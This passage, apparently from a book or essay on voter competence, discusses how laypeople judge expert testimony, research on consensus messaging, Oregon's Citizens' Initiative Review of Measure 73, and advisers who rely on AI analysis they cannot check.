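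Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because claims that only experts can assess now may later be ones that anyone can check. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A layperson who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can conclude that the astronomer has some special knowledge, even without understanding it.

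This test works poorly for ballot measures. An economist's forecast about a tax can be checked only if the tax passes, and even then a recession or a change in oil prices can hide the tax's effect. Voters may do better to look at how accurate the same economist's forecasts were for earlier taxes, if someone has kept a record.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned this kind of reasoning into a checklist for citizens. She ranks expertise on an eight-level scale, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and researchers who publish regularly on the subject, to the leaders of the field. The weight a citizen should give to testimony rises most steeply over the last three levels. A physicist with a doctorate who has done no work on the climate ranks low on climate questions.

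Anderson's citizen also looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations taken out of context, and checks whether experts answer their critics. Her example is a person who denies evolution and claims that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that he hasn't answered the evidence.

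Anderson argues that a high-school education and access to the web are enough to identify a scientific consensus. She tested this on global warming, starting with the top Google result, a Wikipedia article, and found links to surveys of climate research, surveys of climate scientists and statements by 32 national science academies. They all reached the same conclusion.

But global warming is an easy case, because it is so prominent that others had already collected and checked the evidence about who believed what. A voter searching for expert opinion on a capital-gains threshold may find only material from the two campaigns. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That is sound advice about what to believe, but an election has a deadline. If specialists are still divided, the voter has to fall back on another cue, vote no out of caution, or leave the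 question blank. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether judging the reliability of the people who testify solves the problem. The doubt seems strongest when both experts have good credentials, no obvious interests and an answer to every objection.

### Why the experts must judge partly for themselves

Goldman shows why counting experts can mislead. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. A layperson who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more when a thousand followers repeat it, even if the guru is usually right and the followers are therefore right just as often.

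A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree with him 80% of the time in either case, her agreement adds no evidence, even though she sometimes dissents.

She can meet this condition by reaching her conclusion without him, for example by running her own experiment, or by testing his reasoning for objections he missed, carefully enough that she would probably have caught a mistake. Complete independence isn't necessary, since economists who have trained together, used the same data or consulted the same AI model can still add to each other's evidence, though less than their number suggests.

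In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to question the principle is that followers may have chosen their guru carefully. If a thousand doctors compared several specialists before deciding whom to follow, their choice is some evidence that the specialist is reliable, though their later agreement with the specialist on any particular question adds none. Even so, a voter who counts experts still needs to know how they came to agree.

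The Oregon Petition illustrates the danger. Its sponsors claimed that more than 31,000 American scientists had signed a statement rejecting human-caused warming. According to Anderson, only 3,697 of the 31,072 signers in 2008 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them. Some said they had relied on an informal evaluation, which a misleading report sent with the petition may have influenced, so the signers' judgments were probably not very independent.

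A discipline can also share a bias. Goldman notes that researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. A layperson will find this very hard to detect, because the people best able to tell her belong to the same field. Agreement across fields or countries that don't share funders gives her some protection.

### Telling people that scientists agree

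Researchers have run many experiments on whether a consensus cue changes what people think. Most test the "gateway belief model". According to this model, a message first raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate then makes them more likely to believe the scientists' claim and to worry about the problem, and those changes increase support for action.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested this on 1,104 Americans. At the start of a survey, participants estimated what share of scientists agreed on human-caused climate change and answered questions about their own views. Most then saw the consensus figure as text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group didn't. Everyone answered the same questions again at the end.

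In a much larger study, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) randomly assigned 10,527 people to a control message, the 97% message, or the 97% message plus the statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The table compares the 2015 changes with the effect of the plain 97% message in 2024. The 2024 figures are values of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

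| Outcome | United States, 2015: change during the survey, on a 100-point scale | 27 countries, 2024: d |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | +12.7 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +3.9 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | +4.0 | 0.10 |
| Worry | +4.5 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | +1.7 | 0.02 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.47 means the average person who saw the message scored higher than about 68% of the control group. For a d of 0.10 the figure is 54%, and for a d of 0.02 it is 51%, which is hardly different from no effect. Adding the statement that climate change is a crisis did not further increase belief, worry or support.

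So telling people what scientists think changes their view of the consensus much more than it changes their own beliefs, and it changes their support for policy even less. The earlier research reviewed in the 27-country test shows the same pattern, with effects of 0.56 on perceived scientific agreement and about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

The 2015 figures probably overstate the message's effect because they include changes it didn't cause, such as those that come from answering the same questions twice. Van der Linden and colleagues also estimated each link in their chain, and multiplying those estimates gives the effect that passes through perceived agreement. The message raised people's estimates of agreement by 12.8 points, which raised the two beliefs by about 1.5 and 1.9 points and worry by about 1.3. Together, those changes raised support for action by about half a point out of 100.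 Random noise in people's answers could make this figure too low, but even double the effect would be small. The evidence for the later links is also weaker than for the first, because the researchers randomly assigned only the message, not people's beliefs or worries.

People can take scientists' views into account and still change their own beliefs only slightly. Participants in the 27 countries estimated scientific agreement at 85% on average before reading the message, so learning that the figure is 97% corrected a modest error and gave them little reason to rethink their other beliefs. Among people who began with lower estimates, belief that climate change is happening changed more. The samples were also unusually well educated, with 68% holding university degrees, so the message might have a larger effect on the general public. However, *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode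 and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in Germany, where most people already accept climate science, that found the message barely changed attitudes.

A cue about vaccines did better. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* found that a consensus message increased perceived agreement by a d of 0.60 and support for vaccines by 0.44. The control group had only 43 people, so the effect on support is uncertain. But a larger effect would make sense for vaccines, because most parents who believe they are safe have little left to decide, whereas someone who accepts climate science still has to choose between taxes, regulations, subsidies and doing nothing.

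False consensus cues also influence people. Logemann and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which Americans read about the Oregon Petition. In the larger one, with 755 people, those who read about it estimated scientific agreement at 63%, compared with 72% in the control group. Their belief in climate change and support for action also fell, by smaller amounts. Voters can therefore rely on a consensus cue only as far as they can reliably find out who really agrees.

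### When values and party leaders get in the way

People judge who counts as an expert partly by what the expert says. Anderson describes an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author described the risk as low, the figures were 51% and 86%, respectively. Both groups gave the credentials less weight than Goldman would want.

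Kahan argues that both groups are willing to defer to scientists but disagree about what scientists think. The consensus experiments fit this explanation. If people wrongly believe that scientists agree with them, an accurate figure should correct them, and in the 27 countries people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates most. Republicans also responded more than Democrats in the 2015 experiment. These groups started with lower estimates and so had more room to move, but the message didn't widen the gap between the two sides.

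Outside an experiment, voters also hear from politicians. The political scientist David Darmofal concluded in 2005 that Americans were more likely to disagree with experts when political leaders they favoured challenged the experts' view. Climate opinion followed a similar course. Anderson reports that just under half of both Republicans and Democrats believed in 1998 that global warming was happening. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans did, while scientists had become more certain. She attributes the gap to partisan media, to people living and talking mainly with others who agree with them, and to the values that Kahan studied. A single sentence about 97% of scientists competes with these influences and with what politicians say.

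### Economists' agreement

Ballot measures raise economic questions more often than climate ones, and economists agree more than their reputation suggests. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers of a distinguished panel that the University of Chicago's business school surveys on policy questions. They found broad consensus, particularly where economists had already done a lot of research, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. Steelman (2016), in *Why Do Economists and the Public Disagree?*, writes that economists are more divided from the public than from one another.

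Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales measured that division in 2013 by asking the American public the panel's questions. The blog Offsetting Behaviour (2013) reports that the gap between economists and the public averaged 30 percentage points even among Democrats who trusted markets. It was widest on the questions where economists agreed most. If the public disagreed only because it heard economists contradicting one another, the gap should have been narrowest there.

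Sapienza and Zingales also told some people that nearly all economic experts agreed on a claim, but this usually reduced the disagreement only very slightly. Johnston and Ballard (2016) ran a similar test on five policy issues in *Economists and public opinion* and found small to moderate changes in opinion. This is somewhat more encouraging but hardly a sign of deference, and they described the public's trust in economists as tepid.

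One explanation, which *Comparing the opinions of economic experts and the general public* (2016) takes from Sapienza and Zingales, is that people distrust the assumptions built into economists' answers. An economist might say that a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, assuming that the government will return the money or spend it well. A voter who doubts that assumption could accept the economist's reasoning and still oppose the tax. Her doubt is about the legislature, and economists have no special authority on whether she should trust it. If the tax is a ballot measure, she can sometimes check where the money must go, because the text may specify it.

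Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows how hard it is to interpret a vote against expert advice. Den Haan, Ilzetzki and colleagues (2016) note in *Brexit and the economy* that most economic studies before the vote had suggested that leaving would make the country worse off. Some people who voted to leave may have rejected the economists' expertise, while others may have believed the studies but thought that control over laws or immigration was worth the economic loss.

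### Facts and values in a carbon tax

Suppose a state votes on a carbon tax of $50 a tonne. Economists widely agree that carbon taxes are needed, but according to the sociology blog Work in Progress, this agreement hasn't made it easier to win political support for them. A voter who wants to use that consensus has to separate several questions.

She should defer to climate scientists on whether burning fuel warms the planet, and to economists on how much the tax would cut emissions, though she should expect a range of estimates from the economists. Who would pay is mostly arithmetic. If households bear the whole tax and don't change their habits, a household that causes 10 tonnes of emissions a year pays $500, and one that causes 30 tonnes pays $1,500.

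The effect on each household depends on what the state does with the money. If there are equal numbers of the two kinds and the state pays everyone the same dividend, each household gets $1,000 back. The low-emission household gains $500 a year, and the other loses $500. Suppose instead that the state cuts income tax in proportion to earnings, and that the low-emission household earns $30,000 and the other $170,000. They get back $300 and $1,700, so the poorer household loses $200 and the richer one gains $200. An economist can work out these figures and may add that the income-tax cut would do more for growth, but she has no special knowledge of how much growth would justify the poorer household's loss.

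A figure that looks purely technical can also depend on values. Suppose the measure would cost $20 billion now and prevent $100 billion of damage in fifty years. Economists convert future amounts into present ones with a discount rate. At 1% a year, the prevented damage is worth about $61 billion today, but at 5% it is worth about $9 billion, less than the measure costs. The choice of rate is partly factual, since it depends on what the money could earn elsewhere, and partly a judgement about how much people alive in fifty years should count. If 90% of economists said that the benefits exceeded the costs, a voter would need to know which rate they had used before treating their answer as a fact.

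Anderson holds that scientists have no special expertise on such value judgements, and that citizens may criticise a theory for building in the wrong ones. This fits the definition of a competent vote, in which the voter supplies what she cares about and the experts supply the consequences. The most useful expert advice would therefore be conditional. For example, experts could tell her that the tax is worth it if she counts people in fifty years nearly as much as people today, but not if she counts them much less. She could then defer to them on the calculation and make the value judgement herself.

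Technical questions can't always be separated from value judgments. Scientists must decide how much evidence they need before they call something harmful, and a sensible standard depends on whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger, which the facts alone can't settle. They can report the size of the risk and their uncertainty about it. This leaves more of the decision to the voter, but she has to understand more than she would to follow a consensus cue.

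## Panels of citizens that review ballot measures for other voters

A voter who wants to defer to economists on what a carbon tax would do, but make the value judgement herself, needs someone to question the economists, find out what they assumed and write the answers down plainly. Panels of randomly selected voters began doing this in Oregon in 2010. In each Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel studies one ballot measure for several days and writes a statement for all voters.

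The idea came out of long discussions between Ned Crosby, a reformer who had developed "Citizens' Juries" in the 1970s, and John Gastil, a communication scholar who proposed citizen panels for elections in a book in 2000. *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens' Initiative Reviews can improve voters' decision-making* (Gastil, 2017) recounts how two young activists persuaded Oregon's legislature to authorise a trial in 2009 and make the review permanent in 2011. Gastil and his colleagues have also done most of the research on the panels, largely with National Science Foundation money. Their data are unusually good, but Gastil helped to invent the idea they are evaluating.

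### The panel on Measure 73

The first official panel met in Salem, Oregon, from 9 to 13 August 2010 to review Measure 73. Gastil and Knobloch (2010), in *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, observed the panel and surveyed voters afterwards. The measure raised the minimum sentence for people who repeatedly commit certain serious sex crimes from 100 months to 300 months (25 years). It also required at least 90 days in jail for a third drunk-driving offence. The state expected the measure to cost $1.4 million in the first year and between $18 million and $29 million a year after five years.

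Organisers form a panel by drawing 20 to 24 registered voters at random, in proportions that match the electorate. In *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues list the matched characteristics as sex, age, ethnicity, education, place of residence, voting history and party. The panel for Measure 73 had 24 members, and the Oregon Legislature's 2009 bill required them to meet on five consecutive days for a total of at least 25 hours.

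On Monday, staff introduced the process and the measure. On Tuesday, advocates for each side made their case and responded to the other side's. A retired district attorney spoke for the measure, and two representatives of the state's criminal defence lawyers spoke against it. On Wednesday, the panel heard witnesses it had picked from a list that staff prepared with the advocates' help. After most presentations, the panelists split into small groups to identify the main claims and write questions about them. The advocates made their closing arguments on Thursday, and the panelists spent the rest of that day and Friday writing.

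The supporters began strongly, with testimony from victims of drunk drivers and sexual assault, but the opponents then brought crime victims who were against the measure. The supporters also claimed, without giving a source, that every dollar spent on imprisonment saves the state four dollars. Later the panelists saw a chart that showed a saving of $1.03. On Friday, the three panelists who still supported the measure discussed using the four-dollar figure in their part of the statement, but left it out because they couldn't prove it.

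A claim became a "key finding" only if at least 14 of the 24 panelists voted for it, usually by touch pad so that nobody could see how others voted. The panelists for and against the measure then wrote their own arguments and checked each other's, which caught several mistakes, including a large numerical error. The panel also wanted to warn voters that the measure combined two unrelated issues, but organisers said the law didn't allow the warning in the section set aside for it, which had to be neutral.

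The panel opposed Measure 73 by 21 votes to 3. In its statement, *Citizens' Initiative Review of Measure 73*, the majority argued that longer mandatory sentences do little or nothing to deter crime, that the measure would shift power from judges to prosecutors, and that it would cost $238 million over ten years. The Secretary of State printed the statement in the Voters' Pamphlet, which goes to every registered voter before the election.

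### Why a voter might trust the panel

An adviser is worth following if he probably shares the voter's interests and probably knows the subject. A randomly chosen panel meets both conditions fairly well. Its members pay the same taxes and live under the same laws as other voters, they have a week to learn about the measure, and most gain nothing by misleading anyone. They also have to defend their draft to advocates who know the subject and want opposite results, so the statement gets some of the checking that makes advice believable.

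A lopsided panel vote is better evidence than a close one that the panel's interests match a particular voter's. If well-informed Oregonians were evenly divided over a measure and panelists decided independently, a panel of 20 would split 10–10 or 11–9 about half the time. So the 11–9 panel vote for Measure 97, reported in Willamette Week's *Independent Citizen Panel Endorses Proposed $3 Billion Tax Increase* (2016), is very weak evidence of what most voters would have concluded. Under the same assumptions, only about one in 3,600 panels of 24 would split 21–3 or more heavily.

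The panelists on Measure 73 weren't independent, though, because they spent a week together and heard the same witnesses. If one side had better speakers that week, all 24 would have heard them. On Friday, 13 of them said they had arrived undecided, which suggests that most of the persuasion happened at the hearings.

A lopsided vote can also hide a difference in values. The majority's reasons were about deterrence, fair trials and cost. A voter who thinks repeat sex offenders deserve 25 years, whether or not the sentence deters anyone, could accept all the panel's facts and still vote yes. Gastil and Knobloch gave the panel a B− for examining underlying values, the lowest of its ten grades.

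The panel also depends on the people who inform it. One panelist wished that the two sides had brought more information, and another worried about getting only small pieces, possibly out of context. *More About Citizens' Initiative Review*, a post on the political blog BlueOregon, points out that the panel is not quite a random sample, because people can decline the invitation. People who give up a week for a ballot measure are probably more interested in politics than most voters.

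One of the three supporters complained to The Skanner, a Portland newspaper, that some members had dominated the discussion, but she still thought the statement would be valuable to voters. I find her opinion of the statement more persuasive than the panel's generally high satisfaction scores because she was on the losing side.

### What the statement did to votes

In the last weeks before the election, Gastil and Knobloch ran an online experiment with 431 Oregonians who had not yet voted or read the pamphlet. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three documents or nothing, then asked how the person planned to vote on Measure 73.

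| What people read | Had chosen a side | Yes votes among those who had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 69% |
| Introductory letter from the Secretary of State | 56% | 66% |
| Official summary and cost estimate | 74% | 66% |
| The panel's statement | 45% | 40% |

(The 56% is a combined figure for the first two groups.)

The drop from about two-thirds to 40% is the best-known result in this research, but it leaves out undecided people. If we include them, about 38% of people in the first two groups planned to vote yes and 18% planned to vote no. Among those who read the panel's statement, about 18% planned to vote yes and 27% no, and the other 55% hadn't decided. So the statement reduced support by about 20 points but raised opposition by only about 9, and much of its effect was to leave more people undecided.

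The researchers had asked some of the participants in August how they planned to vote. Nearly all the early opponents stayed opposed, whether or not they read the statement. Among early supporters, 71% of those who read it still supported the measure, compared with 88% of those who did not. The statement had the most influence on people who had been undecided in August. Of those who then chose a side, 78% of statement readers opposed the measure, compared with 47% of non-readers.

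The experiment provides convincing evidence of the effect's direction because it randomly assigned what people read. Its estimate of the effect's size is less precise because each group had only slightly more than 100 people, and fewer than half of those who read the statement had chosen a side.

Gastil and Knobloch used the telephone survey to test the effect in the real campaign. Among people who had used the pamphlet, they compared those who had read the panel's statement with those who hadn't, adjusting for age, gender, income, education, political knowledge and relevant values. The odds of supporting Measure 73 were 0.22 times as high among those who had read it. For a voter with a two-thirds chance of voting yes, this would lower the chance to about 31%. But the analysis covered only 114 people, and the plausible range runs from 9% to 64%. At the top of that range, the chance barely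 changes. The survey also couldn't rule out that sceptical voters were more likely to read the statement. In the journal version, *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) described the telephone results as partly mixed.

Measure 73 passed with 56.9% of the vote. Gastil and Knobloch estimated that support was about 66% among voters who were unaware of the panel's statement, 50% among those who considered it partially, and 35% among those who read it thoroughly. If so, the panel reduced the measure's support by about nine points. They chose these figures to fit the surveys and the election result, and call them plausible approximations.

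### Copying the verdict or learning the facts

Readers of the statement could have copied the panel's vote, as they might copy a union's endorsement, or they could have changed their minds because of what the panel found. Critics who worry that panels invite blind deference assume that readers copied the vote. The experiment doesn't show which happened, because the statement printed the 21–3 vote above the arguments.

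Most readers don't seem to have copied the panels' votes. In the final week of the 2010 campaign, more than half of the people who had read the statements said they didn't know how the panels had voted. Most of those who tried to remember got it wrong. A majority also said the panels' votes made no difference to them, although people may not like to admit they follow others.

The second panel of 2010 reviewed Measure 74, which would have set up a supply system for medical marijuana, and supported it by 13 votes to 11. But the panel's first key finding was that the measure's wording was unclear about regulation, operation and enforcement. In the telephone survey, people who had read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than similar people who hadn't. The analysis has the same weaknesses as the one for Measure 73, including a sample of only 113, but the result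 is hard to explain by deference, because copying the panel's verdict would have increased support.

The largest study of what readers learn, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), pooled survey experiments on thirteen reviews held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts. In each experiment, the researchers randomly varied what voters read, then asked them whether claims about the measure were true. They scored each answer from −2 for a confident mistake to +2 for a confident correct answer. The data cover 10,872 voters, 82 claims and 67,120 scores.

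People who hadn't read a panel's statement answered correctly 44% of the time. The article gives a figure of about 60% for readers, but also reports a gain of about ten points, which would make it 54%. The lower figure fits the other statistics better. The average effect on scores was d = 0.18, so a typical reader scored higher than about 57% of non-readers. This is a modest improvement from reading one page, but larger than the effect of the 97% message on belief in climate change.

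Voters who read only a panel's statement answered 50% of questions correctly, compared with 44% for those who read only the state's official guide. Adding the statement to the guide raised the score from 49% to about 60%.

The researchers had enough data to test 69 of the claims separately. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that readers did significantly better on 21 claims and significantly worse on none, with no clear difference on the other 48. People with more faith in ordinary citizens' ability to solve problems by talking learned somewhat more, so trust in the panel seems to help, but only a little.

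The review of Measure 73 was the only one of the thirteen that didn't improve voters' knowledge, yet its statement greatly changed how people voted. The arguments or the verdict may have persuaded people without teaching them the facts the researchers asked about. However, the 2018 article reports an effect on voters' knowledge in the same experiment, perhaps because the two analyses scored the answers differently. The case that made these reviews famous is therefore the weakest evidence that panels change votes by informing people. Researchers could test this better by showing some voters only the panel's vote and others only its findings.

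Some of what these tests measure as knowledge is also just agreement with the panel, so the tests are only as good as the panel's findings. The 2010 telephone survey included the claim that longer mandatory sentences have little or no deterrent effect, which is almost word for word what the panel's majority wrote. A reader who trusted the panel would get this right without understanding anything about deterrence. On Measure 74, readers were more likely to believe that the law forced many patients to buy marijuana on the black market, which Gastil and Knobloch call a modest exaggeration.

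### Gastil's case for panels over party cues

In *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, Gastil (2014) argues that voters need something better than party labels and endorsements. Parties treat policy disputes as chances to gain an advantage, and their labels mean little to the 42% of Americans who called themselves independents in Gallup's 2012 polls. He also thinks optimists make too much of Lau and Redlawsk's experiments, in which roughly 30% of people voted incorrectly, a larger share than the winning margin in any presidential election of the past two centuries.

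He first wanted panels to produce an even simpler cue. In his 2000 book, he proposed that panels of citizens vote on the same bills as legislators, and that the ballot show how often each candidate had agreed with the panels. A voter could then follow people like herself who had studied the issues, without having to read about the issues.

Oregon's citizen review changed his mind. He now describes it as "not so much a voting cue as a voting aid", because voters read the panel's reasons as well as its verdict. His best example is a 2012 measure to spend surplus corporate taxes on schools instead of refunding them. The panel supported the measure 19 to 5, but began its statement by warning that the measure might not increase school funding, because the legislature could move existing school money elsewhere. Opponents could have given the same warning, but voters would have had less reason to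 believe them. In that case, the panel's advantage over a party or campaign was that it disclosed a weakness in the measure it supported.

The weaker part of Gastil's argument is the claim that better information leads to better votes. In 2014 he asked whether anyone could doubt that better-informed citizens make better choices. The Proposition 7 study gives some reason to doubt it, because voters who knew the facts about that measure were no more likely to vote in line with their own preferences. By 2017 Gastil was more cautious, writing that the quality of a vote can't really be known because nobody has the standing to judge it in a society whose members hold different values. But researchers could compare votes with each voter's own preferences, as Burnett and colleagues did on Proposition 7, to test whether a statement brings the two closer. The pooled study of knowledge didn't attempt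 this.

Gastil also compares a panel's statement that people have read with a party label they can use in a second. A party label reaches almost everyone, but a panel's statement helps only voters who open the pamphlet, and it may be most useful to those who need it least. In 2010, 58% of politically knowledgeable readers said a statement had made them consider something new, compared with 37% of readers who knew little about politics. Boudreau's students showed the opposite pattern, probably because they only had to copy an answer.

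### Partisans who think the panel is biased

A neutral panel can still seem biased. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as slanted against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The supporters of Measure 73 reacted much like this. As the panelists grew more sceptical, the supporters threatened to walk out, issued a critical press release and told the panelists that they couldn't understand such a complex issue. Gastil noted the irony that these campaigners were about to ask the whole public to vote on it. The researchers asked advocates in both 2010 reviews to evaluate the process, but the advocates' comments often seemed to depend on which way they thought the panel was leaning.

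Voters' reactions were milder. Among those who read the statement on Measure 73, 46% of the measure's early opponents said the key findings were very important to their decision, compared with 21% of its early supporters. The supporters may have thought the panel was biased, or they may have weighed its findings and disagreed.

In the pooled study, Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the statements. This is encouraging, but many of the measures, on subjects such as casinos and food labels, didn't clearly divide the parties, so the result may not hold for measures that do. People who strongly support a measure may also resist a panel's findings, even if party loyalty makes no difference.

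In 2012, 36% of voters said they trusted the review a lot or completely, 54% a little and 10% not at all. Trust in the state's own explanations in the pamphlet was about the same. Most people don't seem to treat the panel as an authority, though many find it useful.

### How many voters it reaches

By the last week of the 2010 campaign, 42% of likely voters had heard of the review. Among people who had already voted, 65% of those aged 40 or under knew of it, compared with 27% of those over 60. *Evaluating the Impact of Oregon's Citizen Initiative Review (CIR) on Voter Decisions* (Wubbold, 2018) reports that 51% to 54% of voters were aware of the review between 2012 and 2016, and that about two-fifths read the statement before voting. Awareness had therefore roughly stopped growing after the review's second election.

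The review may also affect how people feel about politics. In *Emanating Effects*, Knobloch, Barthel and Gastil (2020) found that voters who became aware of the review grew more confident that government responds to people like them, and that those who used its statements grew more confident in their own political abilities.

The review has always struggled for funding. In 2010, the nonprofit that ran it, Healthy Democracy Oregon, could afford to review only two measures. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, foundations and private donors paid for the panel on Measure 74, without state funds. The 2009 bill allowed panels on no more than three measures. Reviewing all fourteen of California's 2026 propositions the Oregon way would take 336 people and 70 days of hearings. Gastil proposes adding panels gradually until another one is no longer worth the cost.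 This is sensible, but someone must then choose which measures to review.

Organisers have also tested the review in Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Finland and Switzerland. Gastil wrote in 2017 that Oregon's review had run in every even-numbered year since 2010. In November 2026 Oregon had no citizens' initiative on its ballot, for the first time in an even-numbered year since 1966, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 will be the first even-numbered year since 1966 without an initiative* (2026). A proposed hunting ban had fallen short of the required signatures. The 2009 bill provided for reviews of initiatives only, so under its rules even a well-funded panel would have had nothing to review.

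### What a panel could check in an AI analysis

All thirteen reviews in the pooled study took place before campaigns could easily produce an analysis with generative AI. A future panel might have to review a measure like the AI-designed reserve formula imagined earlier, along with the simulations its sponsors offer to defend it.

The panelists couldn't check the simulations themselves, but they could ask how many analyses the sponsors ran and whether they published only the most favourable. They could also ask how far the simulations assumed capital-gains revenue would fall in a recession, and what would happen to the reserve if that revenue fell twice as far. The panel could ask a state budget official to apply the formula to the years before the 2008 financial crisis and work out how long the money would have lasted. That test needs only old revenue figures and arithmetic, so anyone could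 repeat it. Opponents could run their own model, and the panel could report where the two disagreed and why.

The Measure 73 panel worked in a similar way. It left out the four-dollar claim because the claim had no source and a chart contradicted it, without establishing how much imprisonment saves. AI would make such flaws harder to detect, because a campaign can use it to produce a source, a chart and a confident explanation for almost any claim. The panel would then have to check whether the evidence was good, rather than notice that it was missing.

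A panel also can't force anyone to testify, so a company could refuse to explain how its system works. Panelists could report the refusal to voters, who might reasonably treat it as a reason for doubt. A five-day review would leave perhaps only a day or two for questions about the model.

Sometimes a panel's most useful finding would be that nobody could verify the analysis. The 2012 panel on private casinos set a precedent, since its first key finding was that economists disagreed about the long-term effects. But doubt can lead people to vote no defensively, and the statement on Measure 73 left more than half of its readers undecided. A panel that reported that it couldn't check an AI system's formula would probably help to defeat the measure, even if the formula was good.

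## Advisers who rely on AI analysis they cannot check

A citizens' panel that has five days and can question both sides might still have to report that nobody could verify an AI system's formula. A union or newspaper choosing its endorsements has less time and fewer witnesses, and its staff may ask an AI system what the measure would do. Voters who follow the endorsement would then be deferring to an adviser that had itself deferred to the AI.

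Such chains existed before AI, since political directors have long relied on economists and lawyers. But an economist could explain the estimate and say which parts were uncertain. A chatbot can give an adviser a long, fluent analysis of any measure within minutes, without the adviser ever talking to someone who understands it.

### Two messages in one endorsement

When a healthcare union endorses a tax, it tells a voter that people who care about hospitals want the tax to pass. It also tells her that the union thinks the tax would raise the money and hospitals would get it. In the simplified example given earlier, the message about interests corresponds to s and the message about consequences to q.

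Unchecked AI analysis can mainly make an adviser's message about consequences less reliable. Union officials know what they want for their members without asking a model, and a bad forecast doesn't set their interests against the voter's. Californians who voted against the insurers in 1988 needed only the message about interests, which was reliable because an insurance company can tell what a 20% rate cut would do to it.

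An AI-designed reserve formula is harder to judge because whether it would protect hospital budgets in a recession depends on the simulations. A union that can't check them doesn't know whether the measure serves its own members, so its endorsement depends on the AI for both messages.

A group with a lot at stake still has good reason to check. Suppose a union's endorsement will probably decide whether a measure passes, and the right result is worth $20 million to its members. The AI gives the right answer 85% of the time. The union's staff would catch 10% of its errors, and an outside actuary would catch 60%. Hiring her would prevent a wrong endorsement in 7.5% of cases (half of the 15% in which the AI is wrong), which is worth up to $1.5 million on average. If she charges $100,000, the union should hire her.

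The actuary is worth $500,000 to the union if the AI is right 95% of the time, but only $50,000, less than her fee, if it is right 99.5% of the time. The better the AI gets, the less reason the union has to pay someone who could catch the AI's remaining mistakes. This is rational ignorance again, now in the adviser rather than the voter. A newspaper with only its reputation at stake would stop checking at a lower level of AI accuracy.

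The union will also check the parts of the analysis that matter to its members. On a billionaire tax, it would probably look harder at whether the money reaches clinics than at whether rich people would leave, reducing income tax revenue. A voter who cares mostly about schools gets less protection from that check than a nurse does.

### What the adviser adds to the AI's answer

Let a be the probability that the AI is right about what a measure would do, d the probability that the adviser catches an error when the AI makes one, and f the probability that the adviser wrongly overturns a correct answer. The adviser ends up right either by leaving a correct answer alone or by catching a wrong one, so

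q = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.

With a = 0.85, d = 0.1 and f = 0.02, q is 0.833 + 0.015 = 0.848. With a better AI (a = 0.95), q is 0.931 + 0.005 = 0.936. If the adviser's own staff used to be right 75% of the time, voters who follow the endorsement are better off in both cases. But the adviser has added nothing, because forwarding the AI's answer unread would have been right slightly more often, 85% and 95% of the time.

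The adviser improves on the AI only if the AI's accuracy, a, is below d/(d + f). That limit is about 0.83 for the staff in this example, and about 0.97 for an expert who catches 60% of errors (d) and overturns 2% of correct answers (f). An adviser who improves on a mediocre AI can therefore make a better AI's answers slightly less accurate, even if d and f stay the same.

Voters can't see any of this, since the endorsement looks the same as before, and they may go on crediting it to the adviser's own judgement. Suppose the reserve measure's sponsors publish an AI analysis that favours it, and then the union endorses it. A voter who believes that the union studied the measure separately, and that the union is right 80% of the time by itself, would put the probability that the measure is good at about 96%. If the union worked from the same analysis, with the d and f above, the correct figure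 is 86%, compared with 85% from the AI alone. Goldman's point about the guru's followers applies here, because the union would agree with the AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

Voters may be most impressed when an adviser rejects the AI's conclusion, since that looks like independent thought. If the AI is right 85% of the time (a = 0.85), this adviser is right in 47% of the cases where they reject its conclusion. At a = 0.95 the figure drops to 21%, because the AI makes fewer errors for the adviser to catch.

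The averages also don't show which cases the models get wrong. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings in economics and social science and reports that they fail systematically on counter-intuitive cases. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) saw a similar problem in business strategy, where models recommend whatever is in fashion regardless of the firm. An adviser is least likely to catch this kind of error because the wrong answer also sounds right to him.

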